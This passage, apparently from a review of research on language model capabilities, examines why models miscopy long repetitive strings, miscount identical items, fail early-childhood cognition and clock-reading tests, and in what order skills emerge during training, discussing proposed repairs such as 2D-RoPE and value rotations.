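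Copying by position doesn't suit rotary position embedding (RoPE), which most leading models use to let attention take account of how far apart two tokens are. When a model copies a string, the next token to copy is always about one string length back, which is about 100 places for a string of 100 tokens and about 1,000 for a string of 1,000. The model therefore has to adjust to the length of each string and can't learn one fixed distance.

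Wen and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer with this type of encoding cannot correctly copy every string of up to five symbols drawn from a two-symbol alphabet. With two layers and RoPE, some choices of weights can copy much longer strings. Real models have far more than two layers, so their design doesn't rule out copying by position, but training evidently leads them to other solutions.

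Wen and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on random two-symbol strings of 1 to 100 symbols. The models copied strings like these perfectly but did poorly on strings in which one symbol was much more common than the other, as one would expect if they copied by context. Models trained on the lopsided strings could copy almost every type of string up to 100 symbols long, but not longer ones.

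In a two-layer model trained on lopsided strings, some attention went to the markers before and after the original string, which gave a rough signal of position. Other attention matched local context. The position signal broke down beyond the lengths seen in training, and repetition confused the matching. Wen and colleagues conclude that the commercial models also combine position signals with context matching. They could not inspect those models, but this combination would explain why both length and repetition lower the models' accuracy.

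Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, to copy lopsided two-symbol strings, but it still failed their copying tests. The training strings had at most about 1,000 tokens and some test strings had four times as many, so part of this failure is that the model did not generalise to longer strings.

### A limit on runs of one token

Guo and colleagues proved that some transformers cannot both copy a long run of one token and stop in the right place, however wide the network is. The proof applies under two conditions. First, position affects the model only through an amount added to its attention scores, and this amount is constant beyond some distance. A model with no positional encoding meets this condition because the amount is always zero. Second, the computer adds up the contributions to attention one at a time, from left to right, and rounds the total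 after each addition.

The argument depends on rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. It can add 1 to 999 and get 1,000, but the next total, 1,001, rounds back to 1,000, and so does every total after that. Attention adds contributions from earlier positions in a similar way, and identical tokens contribute identical amounts. If the computer stores each number in p bits, it can represent at most 2ᵖ different numbers, so the total stops changing after at most 2ᵖ additions. From then on, the second layer receives the same input for every further token in the run. Its totals stop changing after at most another 2ᵖ tokens, and the same happens in each later layer.

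For a model with no positional encoding, this gives:

longest run before the output stops changing ≤ number of layers × 2ᵖ

For a model with 24 layers and 8-bit numbers, the limit is 24 × 2⁸ = 6,144 tokens. Beyond that, one more repeated token doesn't change the model's predictions. Suppose such a model has to copy 7,000 a's and has written 6,999 of them. If it correctly predicts another a, it will make the same prediction after the 7,000th, when it should stop, and will keep writing a's until it runs out of space.

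The theorem does not cover RoPE, so it doesn't apply to most current models. The limit also rises steeply with precision, and the same formula gives 1,572,864 tokens for 16-bit numbers. The total may stop changing well before that limit, but the theorem alone doesn't explain why Qwen3.5 fails on 300 letters.

Guo and colleagues' experiments show that models with RoPE have trouble with long runs as well. They trained six-layer models on strings of up to 2,000 letters. One in ten of the strings consisted of a single repeated letter, and most of the others contained long blocks. Near the maximum length, the models with RoPE copied 97% of random strings and 81% of strings with blocks of about 100 letters, but only 26% of single-letter strings, though this last figure varied widely between the three training runs. Four other ways of handling position, including no encoding at all, gave even lower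 average accuracy on single-letter strings. All these models had been trained on such strings at these lengths, so neither a lack of examples nor a lack of length generalisation can explain their failures.

### Two repairs

If the trouble lies in how models represent position, a different representation should help. Wen and colleagues designed an encoding called 2D-RoPE, which gives each token a row and a column instead of a single position, and starts a new row at every line break. If the original is on one line and the copy on the next, the 50th token of the copy is in the same column as the 50th token of the original, however long the string is. The model only has to attend to the same column of the previous row, or to one a fixed number of columns away.

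Small one-layer models with 2D-RoPE, trained on strings of up to 100 symbols, copied strings 1,000 times as long without error. Wen and colleagues also pretrained larger models on ordinary text, once with RoPE and once with 2D-RoPE. They then fine-tuned all of these models to copy lopsided two-symbol strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of such strings that each model copied exactly.

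| Weights and pretraining tokens | Encoding | 1K tokens | 2K | 4K | 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million, 7 billion | RoPE | 97.2 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | 2D-RoPE | 97.4 | 69.2 | 33.4 | 2.4 |
| 730 million, 100 billion | RoPE | 99.6 | 29.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | 2D-RoPE | 100.0 | 96.3 | 72.8 | 15.8 |
| 1.4 billion, 28 billion | RoPE | 99.6 | 26.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | 2D-RoPE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 61.8 |

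The figures for RoPE also show that slips are not the main problem. The largest model failed on 0.4% of 1K-token strings. If those failures were independent slips, it should have copied about 99% of strings twice as long, but it copied 27%. The two encodings gave similar scores on common-sense reasoning tests (45.9% for RoPE and 46.8% for 2D-RoPE at the largest size), so the models differed greatly in copying but little in general ability.

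2D-RoPE largely reduces to ordinary RoPE without line breaks, so Wen and colleagues built a version that learns where new rows should begin. When another character replaced the line break, this version still copied strings longer than those in training.

Guo and colleagues changed a different part of attention, the information it retrieves from each token. RoPE affects how much attention each token receives but not this information, so when all the tokens are the same letter, the model retrieves the same information however it divides its attention. Guo and colleagues' value rotations alter the information according to how far away the token is. This lets each position record its distance from the marker at the start of the original or of the copy.

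The model records this distance as four remainders, from division by 5, 7, 11 and 13. For the 100th letter, they are 0, 2, 1 and 9. No two distances below 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 have the same four remainders, so each set of remainders identifies one position. To find the next letter, the model looks for the position in the original whose remainders are one step further on. If it finds the end marker there, it stops.

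A two-layer model with value rotations, trained on strings of up to 2,000 letters, made no errors at any length tested in that range. On strings of 2,000 to 5,000 letters, it copied an average of 98.0% of random strings and 99.8% of single-letter strings. At 5,008 letters, just past the point where the remainders start to repeat, its accuracy on random strings dropped to 0.35%. This sudden drop is strong evidence that the model copied by position. But Guo and colleagues trained it only to copy, and the effect of value rotations on a general language model is still untested.

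Both repairs suggest that models can copy, but fail on repetitive strings because of how they represent position. This also helps explain how the same models can do advanced work. Writing a proof or a program requires constantly copying names and formulas, but usually in contexts that occur only once. Copying by context is probably enough for that, and current models do it well. A model can therefore be able to copy a formula but not 3,000 identical letters, even though a person might regard both as the same skill.

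### Counting identical items

In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), Dai and Fan asked 126 models and variants how many a's there were in sequences such as "a, a, a, a". The models had to answer with a single number and could not use tools. Dai and Fan defined a model's stable counting capacity as the greatest length at which its answers were off by less than 5% on average. According to their supplement, *The Limits of Exact State Tracking in Language Models*, Claude Opus 4 reached 2,176, GPT-5.4 reached 608 and GPT-4o reached 88. Many smaller models failed at 32, the shortest length tested. Each later version of Opus listed scored lower than the one before, with 1,920 for version 4.1, 1,536 for 4.5 and 768 for 4.6.

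A model can pass this test with an answer that is only roughly right. Dai and Fan therefore used a stricter measure in a revised version of the study, *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (2026). They measured a model's capacity, the length up to which it gives the exact count more often than not. They tested 205 models, many of them both with and without reasoning. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89. From the oldest models to the newest, the median grew 1.6-fold, while the amount of text that models can take in grew about 80-fold.

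Accuracy fell abruptly, not gradually, as the sequences grew. If the models made independent slips, the length would have to increase about sevenfold for accuracy to fall from 80% to 20%. In a typical model, accuracy fell that far while the length grew by only a tenth of the model's capacity. Below that capacity, most models were nearly always right. This looks like a procedure that works only over a limited range, since neither a missing skill nor random slips would produce this pattern.

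The wrong answers show that the models often kept track of part of the count. Past its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash was 100 too low in 32 of 47 errors, and the last digit of its answers stayed correct up to the longest sequence tested. When it had to write the number in words, it was again 100 too low in 31 of 62 errors, so it did not lose the hundred while writing the digits. Other models gave round numbers regardless of the true count, which looks more like guessing.

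One model counted up to 89 a's separated by commas, but only up to 19 separated by section signs (§). A person who can count a's can do so with either separator, so the models apparently don't use a general rule that adds one for every item. Still, models that counted further with one combination of symbol and separator usually did so with the others. Differences between models accounted for about three quarters of the variation in a test of 16 models.

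In 77 models that Dai and Fan tested with reasoning on and off, reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens, but the median change in capacity was zero. Dai and Fan suggest that written notes are of little use here because the items are identical. A model can write "40 so far", but nothing in the text shows which "a" was the 40th. A person could tick off each item with a pencil. The closest equivalent for a model would be to write the sequence out again with a number beside each item, but it would have to stop at the right place, which is where copying goes wrong. In three models that Dai and Fan tested further, written working did help with tasks whose intermediate results have distinct names. These models could handle several times as many steps in such tasks as they could count items.

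Counting in images has a similar limit. *Give the Model a Finger* (October 2026) reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro could both count up to about 150 dots in a picture, with a wide margin of error, and undercounted beyond that. Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model, could count only up to about 6.

Counting may still be connected to more advanced abilities. The research group METR estimates the length of the tasks an AI model can complete, measured by how long they take people. Models with a higher counting capacity tended to do better on this measure, even after Dai and Fan controlled for general ability. Counting had little connection with scores on knowledge and coding tests beyond what general ability could explain. Perhaps both long tasks and counting require a model to keep track of something that changes at every step. But a correlation cannot show that one ability depends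 on the other, and Dai and Fan don't claim that it does. A model can also answer incorrectly without losing the count altogether. In *Count Me If You Can* (2026), Bai and Mehrotra could still read the count from the internal activity of two models that gave wrong answers.

### Counting the letters in a word

In the best-known counting error, many models have given the wrong answer when asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". The usual explanation is tokenisation. Models receive text as tokens rather than individual letters, so counting the letters in a word depends on having learned its spelling.

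Xu and Ma (2025), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, tested this explanation and two others, which attribute the failure to the models' architecture and to their training data. All three imply that the failure comes from pretraining and is probably unavoidable afterwards. Xu and Ma rejected this conclusion because they found ways to get correct answers from the same models. Having the model reason before it answered was the most reliable, ahead of fine-tuning and adding examples to the prompt. Models that specialised in mathematics or programming also had trouble with the counting questions, so their advanced skills did not automatically carry over to this simple one.

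These findings don't rule out that tokenisation makes the task harder. If a model first writes out "s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y", each letter usually becomes a separate token, and the model can then count the r's. That would explain why reasoning helps with letters in a word but not with long sequences of a's, which the model already receives as separate items. A model that succeeds this way can spell the word and count to three, but it fails when it has to do both at once without writing anything down, so it has the skill but has difficulty using it.

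Tokenisation is a much weaker explanation for the other failures in this section. Wen and colleagues gave every symbol its own token, and the models still miscopied the strings. Dai and Fan separated the items with commas and counted items, not tokens. They found that changing the symbol or separator could shift a model's limit even when the number of tokens barely changed. Tokenisation plays a part in Guo and colleagues' tests, because the tokeniser may merge repeated letters. One widely used tokeniser turns 300 b's into 75 tokens of four b's each, but the model still has to copy a run of 75 identical tokens, which is the same problem on a smaller scale.

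### Writing code to copy or count

For many practical purposes, these results don't matter, because a model can write a program that copies or counts perfectly. If the text is in a file, one short command can copy it or count its characters without the model having to reproduce the text. A developer could also give a program direct access to the user's message.

When a model writes a program to count text that is only in the prompt, it usually has to copy the text into the program first. Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, sometimes answered Dai and Fan's counting question with a few lines of Python instead of a number. The program began by storing the sequence of a's in a variable, so the model had to copy the sequence before a computer could count it.

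Dai and Fan tested this step by asking two models to copy a sequence into a tool call, the text a model writes to operate another program. Both copied sequences of up to a few hundred items exactly but made errors on longer ones. The models could copy longer sequences than they could count, so a counting program would help with lengths between the two limits. Above the copying limit, the program would be counting a sequence that contained copying errors.

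The reply also bears on whether programming requires counting. To write a program that counts, a model must know which instruction returns the length of a list, but the computer does the counting. So a model that programs well but miscounts 400 a's has not solved a harder problem while failing one of its parts, though its combination of abilities is unusual. It would have done so if it had correctly predicted the output of a counting program, without running it, on a sequence that it could not count when asked directly.

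## Tests of abilities that children acquire early

Infants know that a hidden toy still exists long before they can figure out how a machine works. Many developmental psychologists regard such early abilities as a foundation for later ones, so researchers have tested whether models that do well on tests of the later abilities also have the early ones. The early abilities are prerequisites in much the same sense as skills that are taught first, although children pick up most of them without lessons.

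Most of these tests use pictures or videos, so they need multimodal models, which take in images as well as text. In a typical multimodal model, a network called an image encoder converts the picture into lists of numbers, which the language model processes together with the text. If the encoder loses a detail, the language model can't use it, so a wrong answer may come from poor vision rather than a missing concept.

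### Twelve abilities in developmental order

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget proposed that children's thinking develops in four stages. In the sensorimotor stage, from birth to about age 2, infants learn about the world by sensing and moving. In the transitional preoperational stage, from 2 to about 7, children get better at using symbols. In the concrete operational stage, from about 7, they can reason systematically about physical things. In the formal operational stage, from 11 or 12, they can also reason about abstract and hypothetical ideas.

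Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, based the CoreCognition benchmark on these stages. Its 1,503 questions cover 12 abilities, and many of the questions are adapted from classic experiments with children. To test object permanence, for example, the researchers showed models a video in which someone hides a ball under one of several cups and shuffles them. The models then had to say where the ball was. The benchmark has no questions for the preoperational stage because the researchers regard it mainly as a transition.

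Li and colleagues tested 230 models with 11 different prompts. (An appendix lists 219 models, after they removed 12 that gave too many unusable answers.) They asked each question several times, with the answer options in a different order each time, so that a model could not score well by favouring one position. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for people and for three of the models. GPT-o1 and QVQ-72B are reasoning models.

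| Ability | People | GPT-4o | GPT-o1 | QVQ-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sensorimotor** | | | | |
| Boundary: where one object ends and another begins | 86 | 87 | 79 | 83 |
| Continuity: a partly hidden object is still one object | 79 | 63 | 64 | 65 |
| Permanence: unseen objects still exist | 88 | 53 | 57 | 53 |
| Spatiality: where objects are in space | 76 | 68 | 61 | 70 |
| Perceptual constancy: distant objects only look smaller | 91 | 81 | 88 | 80 |
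| **Concrete operational** | | | | |
| Intuitive physics: how objects fall and move | 92 | 59 | 75 | 59 |
| Perspective-taking: what someone else sees | 92 | 43 | 55 | 83 |
| Conservation: pouring water doesn't change its amount | 89 | 70 | 78 | 81 |
| Hierarchical relations: all roses are flowers | 72 | 58 | 75 | 45 |
| **Formal operational** | | | | |
| Intentionality: what someone else wants | 82 | 85 | 88 | 31 |
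| Mechanical reasoning: how a system works | 88 | 78 | 85 | 50 |
| Tool use: which object serves a purpose | 92 | 97 | 98 | 95 |

GPT-4o answered 43% of the perspective-taking questions correctly, compared with 92% for people, but it scored higher than people on tool use (97% to 92%). Across all the models, scores were significantly higher on formal operational abilities than on the abilities of either earlier stage.

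The pattern is less consistent for individual abilities. GPT-4o matched people on object boundaries, which infants learn to recognise, and fell further behind them in mechanical reasoning than in spatiality. Its biggest deficits were in perspective-taking, permanence and intuitive physics.

### Whether the early questions are easier

The stages are meant to follow the order in which children acquire abilities, but the questions about early abilities aren't necessarily simpler. Li and colleagues deliberately made their questions harder than the tests psychologists give to children, and they took their human scores from 20 online workers rather than from children. These workers did worse on spatiality, a sensorimotor ability, than on tool use, so the questions about earlier abilities weren't always easier for them.

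A hard question can measure more than the early ability. To answer the question about the cup video, a model has to follow the right cup through the shuffle. If it loses track, it will choose the wrong cup even if it correctly assumes that the ball still exists. An infant who looks for a toy under a cloth shows object permanence without having to track anything.

Some of the placements are also debatable. Li and colleagues treat understanding intentions as a late ability, maturing around age 12, but they cite research in which ten-month-old infants inferred how much someone valued a goal from the person's effort to reach it. They say perspective-taking develops between ages 3 and 6, but place it in a stage that starts at about 7. Children acquire a simple version of either ability much earlier than a sophisticated one, so knowing which ability a question tests is not enough to determine how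 advanced the question is.

### Size, reasoning and prompts

If models acquired early abilities first and built later ones on them, one might expect larger models to do better on both. Li and colleagues fitted a straight line to score against model size for each ability. For all of the nine early abilities except perceptual constancy and hierarchical relations, scores rose significantly less with size than they did for the late abilities. Larger models did worse at perspective-taking, which Li and colleagues attribute to a growing tendency to answer from the camera's point of view.

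Reasoning did not clearly improve performance either. Li and colleagues compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly and found no significant difference on 10 of the 12 abilities. The reasoning models did somewhat better on perceptual constancy, though the difference could be due to chance, and significantly worse on perspective-taking. GPT-o1 scored well above GPT-4o on intuitive physics, but the two models may differ in many ways besides reasoning.

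When Li and colleagues put a short description of the ability being tested before the question, accuracy rose by more than 6%, while most other prompts made no improvement. A description can't teach a model to see the world from another person's position, so at least part of the deficit must come from failing to apply knowledge the model already has, or from not understanding what the question was about.

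### Correlations between early and late abilities

Li and colleagues also examined whether the models that were better at early abilities were better at late ones. They used the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two scores rise together along a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Many of the correlations were below 0.4, meaning that differences in one score accounted for less than 16% of the variation in the other (0.4² = 0.16). Permanence, spatiality, continuity, perspective-taking, conservation and intuitive physics correlated weakly with most later abilities. Several of the late abilities correlated strongly with one another. They concluded that the early abilities don't support the late ones in models as they do in people.

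In the same study, Li and colleagues also compared the models' CoreCognition scores with their results on 26 public benchmarks and on nine more advanced abilities from another test. All the early abilities except perspective-taking and intuitive physics correlated strongly with nearly all of these results. Li and colleagues take this as support for the view that advanced reasoning requires core knowledge. That view is hard to reconcile with the conclusion they drew from the weak correlations.

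As with counting and long tasks, the strong correlations don't show that one ability depends on another. A developer with better data and more computing power may produce a model that is better at both object permanence and science questions, even if the model never uses object permanence to answer the science questions. A weak correlation doesn't show that the abilities are independent either, because if every model has enough of the early ability for the later task, further differences in the early ability won't affect the later score.

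The choice of models can also reverse a correlation. In the published results for 30 models, seven, including QVQ-72B, scored between 55% and 83% on perspective-taking but only 24% to 35% on understanding intentions. The other 23 all scored at least 51% on intentions, and all but one scored under 45% on perspective-taking. Across all 30 models, the correlation between the two abilities is about −0.8, but without those seven it is about +0.4. Li and colleagues do not explain the split. Because no model scored between 35% and 51% on intentions, the split may come from a difference in how the models were tested or how they formatted their answers.

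Together, the correlations suggest that a model's scores on early abilities give some indication of its general quality, but that it can score highly on the benchmark's late abilities while scoring poorly on several early ones.

### Reversing the right answer

A model can also correctly answer a question that tests an early ability without having that ability. Long bridges in photographs usually have a constant width, so a model that has read about perspective can say that a bridge only appears to narrow, without examining the picture. Li and colleagues tested for such shortcuts with a method they call concept hacking. For 45 questions, they changed only the relevant feature of each scene, so that the opposite answer became correct. In the altered bridge picture, for example, the bridge really does get narrower.

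A model that can apply perceptual constancy should get both versions right. One that relies on the familiar answer should get only the original right. One that answers as if distant objects actually shrink should get only the altered version right, and its correct answer about the altered bridge will be an accident. Li and colleagues therefore count any model that fails the original as lacking the ability, whatever it answers on the altered version.

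Most models did better than chance on both versions but worse than people. One group, which included GPT-4o and some of the other largest and best models, did well on the originals but worse than chance on the altered versions, as they would if they relied on a shortcut. For example, GPT-4o explained that converging lines made the altered bridge appear to narrow, although the bridge in the picture really was narrower at the far end. Another group had the opposite pattern.

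Pairing questions is clearly better than asking only one, because a model is less likely to succeed twice by guessing or repeating a familiar answer. However, 45 pairs is fewer than four per ability. Li and colleagues note that almost no model was equally accurate on both versions, but with so few questions, luck alone could easily produce a gap of 10 percentage points. Luck is very unlikely to explain why some models did well on one version and worse than chance on the other.

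Poor vision could explain why a model gives the same answer to both pictures, though. To recognise that a bridge really tapers, a model has to compare its width at several distances and allow for perspective. If the encoder doesn't preserve enough detail for this, the language model will receive almost identical input for the two pictures and give the same answer to both. A person shown blurred copies might also answer this way.

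### Seeing and understanding

Later tests give more reason to suspect vision. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The six tasks covered vocabulary, sentence understanding, mathematics, pattern completion, other people's beliefs and emotions, and mental rotation (recognising a rotated shape). Because children did the tasks too, the researchers didn't have to assume which questions children find easy.

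Larger models generally did better, which was not true of most of the early abilities in CoreCognition. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every mathematics question in the analysis correctly. But every model, including these two and Gemini 3 Flash, was close to chance on mental rotation. Tan and colleagues point out that specialised vision networks can do mental rotation very well, so this limit does not apply to artificial networks in general.

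In mathematics, children had difficulty with multiplication and fractions, while the hardest task for the models was counting the objects in a picture. Children were better than the models at addition and worse at fractions. A child usually learns to count objects long before learning fractions, so the models appear to have an advanced skill without its foundation, although the image encoder may be partly responsible. A fraction can be given to a model in text, but a group of objects has to pass through the encoder. Tan and colleagues also attribute part of the difference to weak vision and suggest that better cognitive models will need better vision components.

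The models' mistakes partly resembled children's. In mathematics and sentence understanding, the smallest models tended to choose the same wrong answers as less able children, who were often younger, while larger models' answers were closer to those of more able children. However, the order of difficulty within each task differed between models and children.

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests vision with 388 questions, including finding differences between pictures, following lines through a tangle and imagining objects from another side. In January 2026, the best model tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, compared with 94.1% for adults. In a small comparison with children, it was about 20% behind six-year-olds. It correctly answered only 13% of the questions about following lines, compared with about 90% for people.

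The scores rose quickly. In July 2026, the Chinese AI company Moonshot reported in the model card *Kimi K3* that its own model scored 85.7% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5%. Both models were allowed to write and run Python programs, but Gemini 3 Pro Preview was not, so the figures don't measure progress in unaided vision. *Kimi K2.6*, the card for an earlier Moonshot model, reports that the model scored 39.8% without Python and 68.5% with it.

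A program can enlarge part of a picture, measure distances or trace a line one pixel at a time. If the model succeeds once it has these measurements, it must have understood what the question required and lacked only the information in the picture. However, a program that finds the way through a maze does the tracking for the model as well as the seeing. Better results with a program therefore show that the model can work around the weakness, but leave open whether it could follow a line without help.

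### Reading clocks

Reading a clock combines the simple skills of telling the hands apart, judging the direction of each and converting the two directions into a time. Children usually learn it at school, so it is not an early ability in Piaget's sense. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, reports results from ClockBench, a test with 180 clock designs and 720 questions. In March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort, read 50.6% of the clocks correctly, compared with about 90% for people.

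When people misread a clock, their median error was three minutes, while the models' median errors ranged from about one to three hours. Slightly misjudging a hand's direction would produce an error of only a few minutes, so the models' larger errors suggest a more basic mistake, such as confusing the hands. Reasoning did not always help. The version of Qwen3-VL that writes a chain of thought scored 14.4%, while the version that answers directly scored 39.4%.

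Stanford HAI contrasts these results with the gold-medal score of Google's Gemini Deep Think at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. But a different model scored the 50.6% on the clocks, and competition mathematics doesn't involve reading clocks or solving visual puzzles.

In *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, Fu, González and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to test their suspicion that models struggle with clocks because they have seen too few showing different times. After training on 5,000 artificial images, models read familiar clocks better but still failed on real photographs and on clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. When a model confused the two hands, it also judged their directions less accurately. Stanford HAI concludes that the difficulty comes less from a lack of training data than from having to combine several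 visual cues.

A different training method worked better on a controlled set of clocks. *State Beyond Appearance* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, initially read 16.8% of them to within one minute, compared with 22.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. After targeted training, the small model read 67.2%, so a model of its size and basic design can learn to read most of these clocks.

Its remaining mistakes were often large. The trained model was within five minutes on 77.6% of the clocks, but its average error across all clocks was still 23.5 minutes. Even if it was a full five minutes off on each of the clocks within that range, its error on the rest must have averaged almost an hour and a half. On those clocks, about one in five, it still made the kind of mistake a child makes by mixing up the hands.

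## The order in which skills appear during training

If a harder skill needs a simpler one, the model should learn the simpler one first or at the same time. Researchers can check this when a developer publishes checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. They give every checkpoint the same tests and note when the model begins to pass each one. Pretraining text isn't ordered by difficulty, so if skills appear in a regular order, it can't be because the model saw easier text first.

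In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked models' performance on 91 short tasks during training. The 53 simple tasks include copying a string, forming a plural, translating a word and naming a country's capital. The other 38 are composite tasks, such as translating the Spanish "hola" into English and spelling the result backwards ("olleh"). An answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the expected one.

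The models come from four open families (OLMo-2, OLMo-3, Pythia and LLM360) and have between 410 million and 13 billion weights. Liu and colleagues took about 20 checkpoints of each model, none from after the first trillion tokens of training. A task's emergence time is the first checkpoint where the model's accuracy on it passes a fixed threshold (80% in the main comparison).

### An order that models share

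Copying emerged first, followed by other simple string operations, picking facts out of a passage, and working out whom a pronoun refers to. Logic and simple world knowledge came next, then multi-step arithmetic and more complex reasoning.

Different models learned the tasks in a similar order. Liu and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two models learn the tasks in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. It averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs of models. The lowest value, 0.64, was between the largest and smallest models. The correlation between LLM360's two models was 0.87, although one trained on much more code than the other.

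In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than either of its two simple tasks. In 19 cases it emerged before one of them, and in 3 before both. If the order were random and there were no ties, the composite would come last in a third of cases, or about 25.

It isn't clear what the 76 cases are. The appendix lists 38 composites, which would give 380 combinations across ten models. The cases also can't be pairings of one composite with one of its two parts, which would total 76, because in three cases the composite came before both parts. The 29% share of exceptions is therefore only a rough guide to how common they are.

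### Why the expected order is partly forced

A model that does a composite task by doing its parts can hardly be better at the whole than at either part:

accuracy on the whole ≤ the lower of the accuracies on the parts

If errors on the parts are independent, accuracy on the whole is the product of the two, which is lower still. Suppose a model gets steadily better at forming "-ing" words and at capitalising, and combines the two without any extra difficulty:

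| Checkpoint | "-ing" form | Capitals | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 75% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 82% | 85% | 69.7% |
| 3 | 90% | 92% | 82.8% |

Both parts pass the 80% threshold at the second checkpoint and the composite passes it at the third, but the model learned no new skill in between. If it were equally accurate on both parts, it would need about 89.4% on each to reach 80% on the composite.

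A model that learned the composite skill without using the parts would probably show the same order. Few texts involve reversing a translated word, so the model would have few examples and would learn the skill slowly. The 54 cases therefore can't show whether models build the composite from its parts or learn it separately.

Some of these comparisons may carry even less information. A composite that never reaches the threshold can't come before its parts, so it automatically agrees with the expected order. Of the 38 composites, 14 involve reversal, and Liu and colleagues note that such composites usually stayed at zero throughout training. Two tasks that emerge between the same two checkpoints also look simultaneous, and a tie counts as agreement. Liu and colleagues put the gap between checkpoints at roughly 20 billion tokens, though 20 checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion tokens would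 be about 50 billion apart. A model can learn many of the easiest tasks within one such gap.

Better evidence supports the idea that composite tasks require something beyond their parts. Liu and colleagues tried to predict a model's accuracy on a composite task over the course of training from the learning curves of other tasks that the model represents similarly. For the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 model, the predictions were off by an average of 6.8 percentage points when they used both simple and composite tasks, and by 20.8 points when they used only simple ones. Using only simple tasks also increased the error for every other model. Composite tasks apparently develop in similar ways that can't be predicted from simple tasks alone, which fits the finding of Yu and colleagues that combining facts is a separate skill from knowing them.

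### What the exceptions have in common

Only the exceptions, where a composite skill passes the threshold before one of its component skills does, could show that a model learned the composite skill without that component. In these cases, the model can't be relying on the component skill, at least not in the form the researchers tested.

That qualification matters for the three cases in which the composite came before both parts. All three involve giving a first letter. In the simple version, the input is a phrase such as "the cat went up the tree", and the answer is "t". In the composites, the input is a single word, so the model might have to turn "AFGHANISTAN" into "a". A model that could find the first letter of a word but not yet of a phrase would pass the composite first, even though it already had the simpler skill in the form the composite needs.

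Luck is a less likely explanation, because the simple test has 190 phrases and each first-letter composite has at least 171 words. At an accuracy of 80%, the typical sampling error for tests of this size is about 3 points.

Some composite tasks also allow a shortcut around one of their parts. One task is to translate an English word into Spanish and give the first letter of the translation. For "hello" the answer is "h", from "hola", but a model could also get it by giving the first letter of "hello". The shortcut would have to work for most of the words to lift accuracy above 80%, so it may account for few of the exceptions or none.

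A mismatch between a simpler skill and the task used to test it can also make skills appear in the expected order. The simple capitalising task uses single letters, such as "b", while the composite requires the model to capitalise a whole word. The simple task is therefore easier than the skill the composite needs, and this alone makes the composite appear later. A fairer test would ask the same checkpoint to write the word "running" in capitals. Until someone runs this kind of test for the 19 weaker exceptions, they remain possible but weak examples of a composite learned without one of its simpler skills.

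### What the threshold measures

How closely models agree on the order in which tasks emerge depends heavily on how one defines emergence. Liu and colleagues also tried relative thresholds, under which a task emerges when the model reaches a given fraction of its own best accuracy on that task. This table shows how well the orders agreed under those thresholds.

| A task emerges when accuracy reaches | Mean correlation | Lowest correlation |
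|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 80%, at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Half of the model's best | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| Four fifths of the model's best | 0.50 | 0.08 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that relative thresholds are misleading about when weak models learn a skill. A model that gets at most 10% of a task right reaches half of its best score at 5%, when it still can't usefully do the task. A fixed threshold avoids this, and they argue that it marks when the underlying computation starts to work.

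That is a fair objection to relative thresholds, but fixed thresholds mix up when a model learns a task with how well it eventually does it. A model may start improving on a hard task early and still not reach 80% until late in training. Liu and colleagues also rank all the tasks a model never masters as tied for last place. If two models fail the same hard tasks, their orders match on those tasks even though neither model learned them. The shared order is therefore partly a ranking of difficulty, and the order in which models start to learn tasks seems to vary more.

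### Copying comes first, but only in a limited form

Copying can be the first skill to emerge even though leading models still miscopy long repetitive strings, because the copying test of Liu and colleagues consists of 20 short strings such as "gTpigTHK". The pair "gT" occurs twice in this string, so predicting the next character can take three characters of context instead of two. An induction head can handle such a string easily.

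The skill that appears early is thus copying short, distinctive text. An emergence time records when a model first passes one version of a task, not how far the skill extends. Training may produce a procedure that works for most ordinary text and then provide few examples that require extending it, which would explain why models copy early but still fail later. For copying, the simple skill does come before the advanced ones, but it is incomplete at first and can remain so.

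### Comparison with the school curriculum

In *From Next-Token to Mathematics*, Mishra, Poesia and Goodman (2024) compared the order in which models learn math skills with the order in a school curriculum. Their test, MathCAMPS, covers 44 skills from kindergarten to eighth grade in the Common Core, a widely used American curriculum. In the 2025 version of the study, they report that models acquire the skills in an order that "measurably correlates" with the curriculum, even though the training text is in random order. In *Watching an LLM learn math skills* (2025), Ai2, which develops the OLMo models, describes the order as simple arithmetic first and then algebra.

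The first version of the study followed Pythia 12B, a model that never became good at mathematics. After 28,000 training steps, the model did best at adding and subtracting within 5, a kindergarten skill. At 57,000 steps, its best skills were still adding and subtracting within 5 (37% correct), along with two kinds of first-grade word problem with numbers up to 20. Around the middle of training, it began evaluating expressions with exponents, such as squares and cubes, which the curriculum places in sixth grade.

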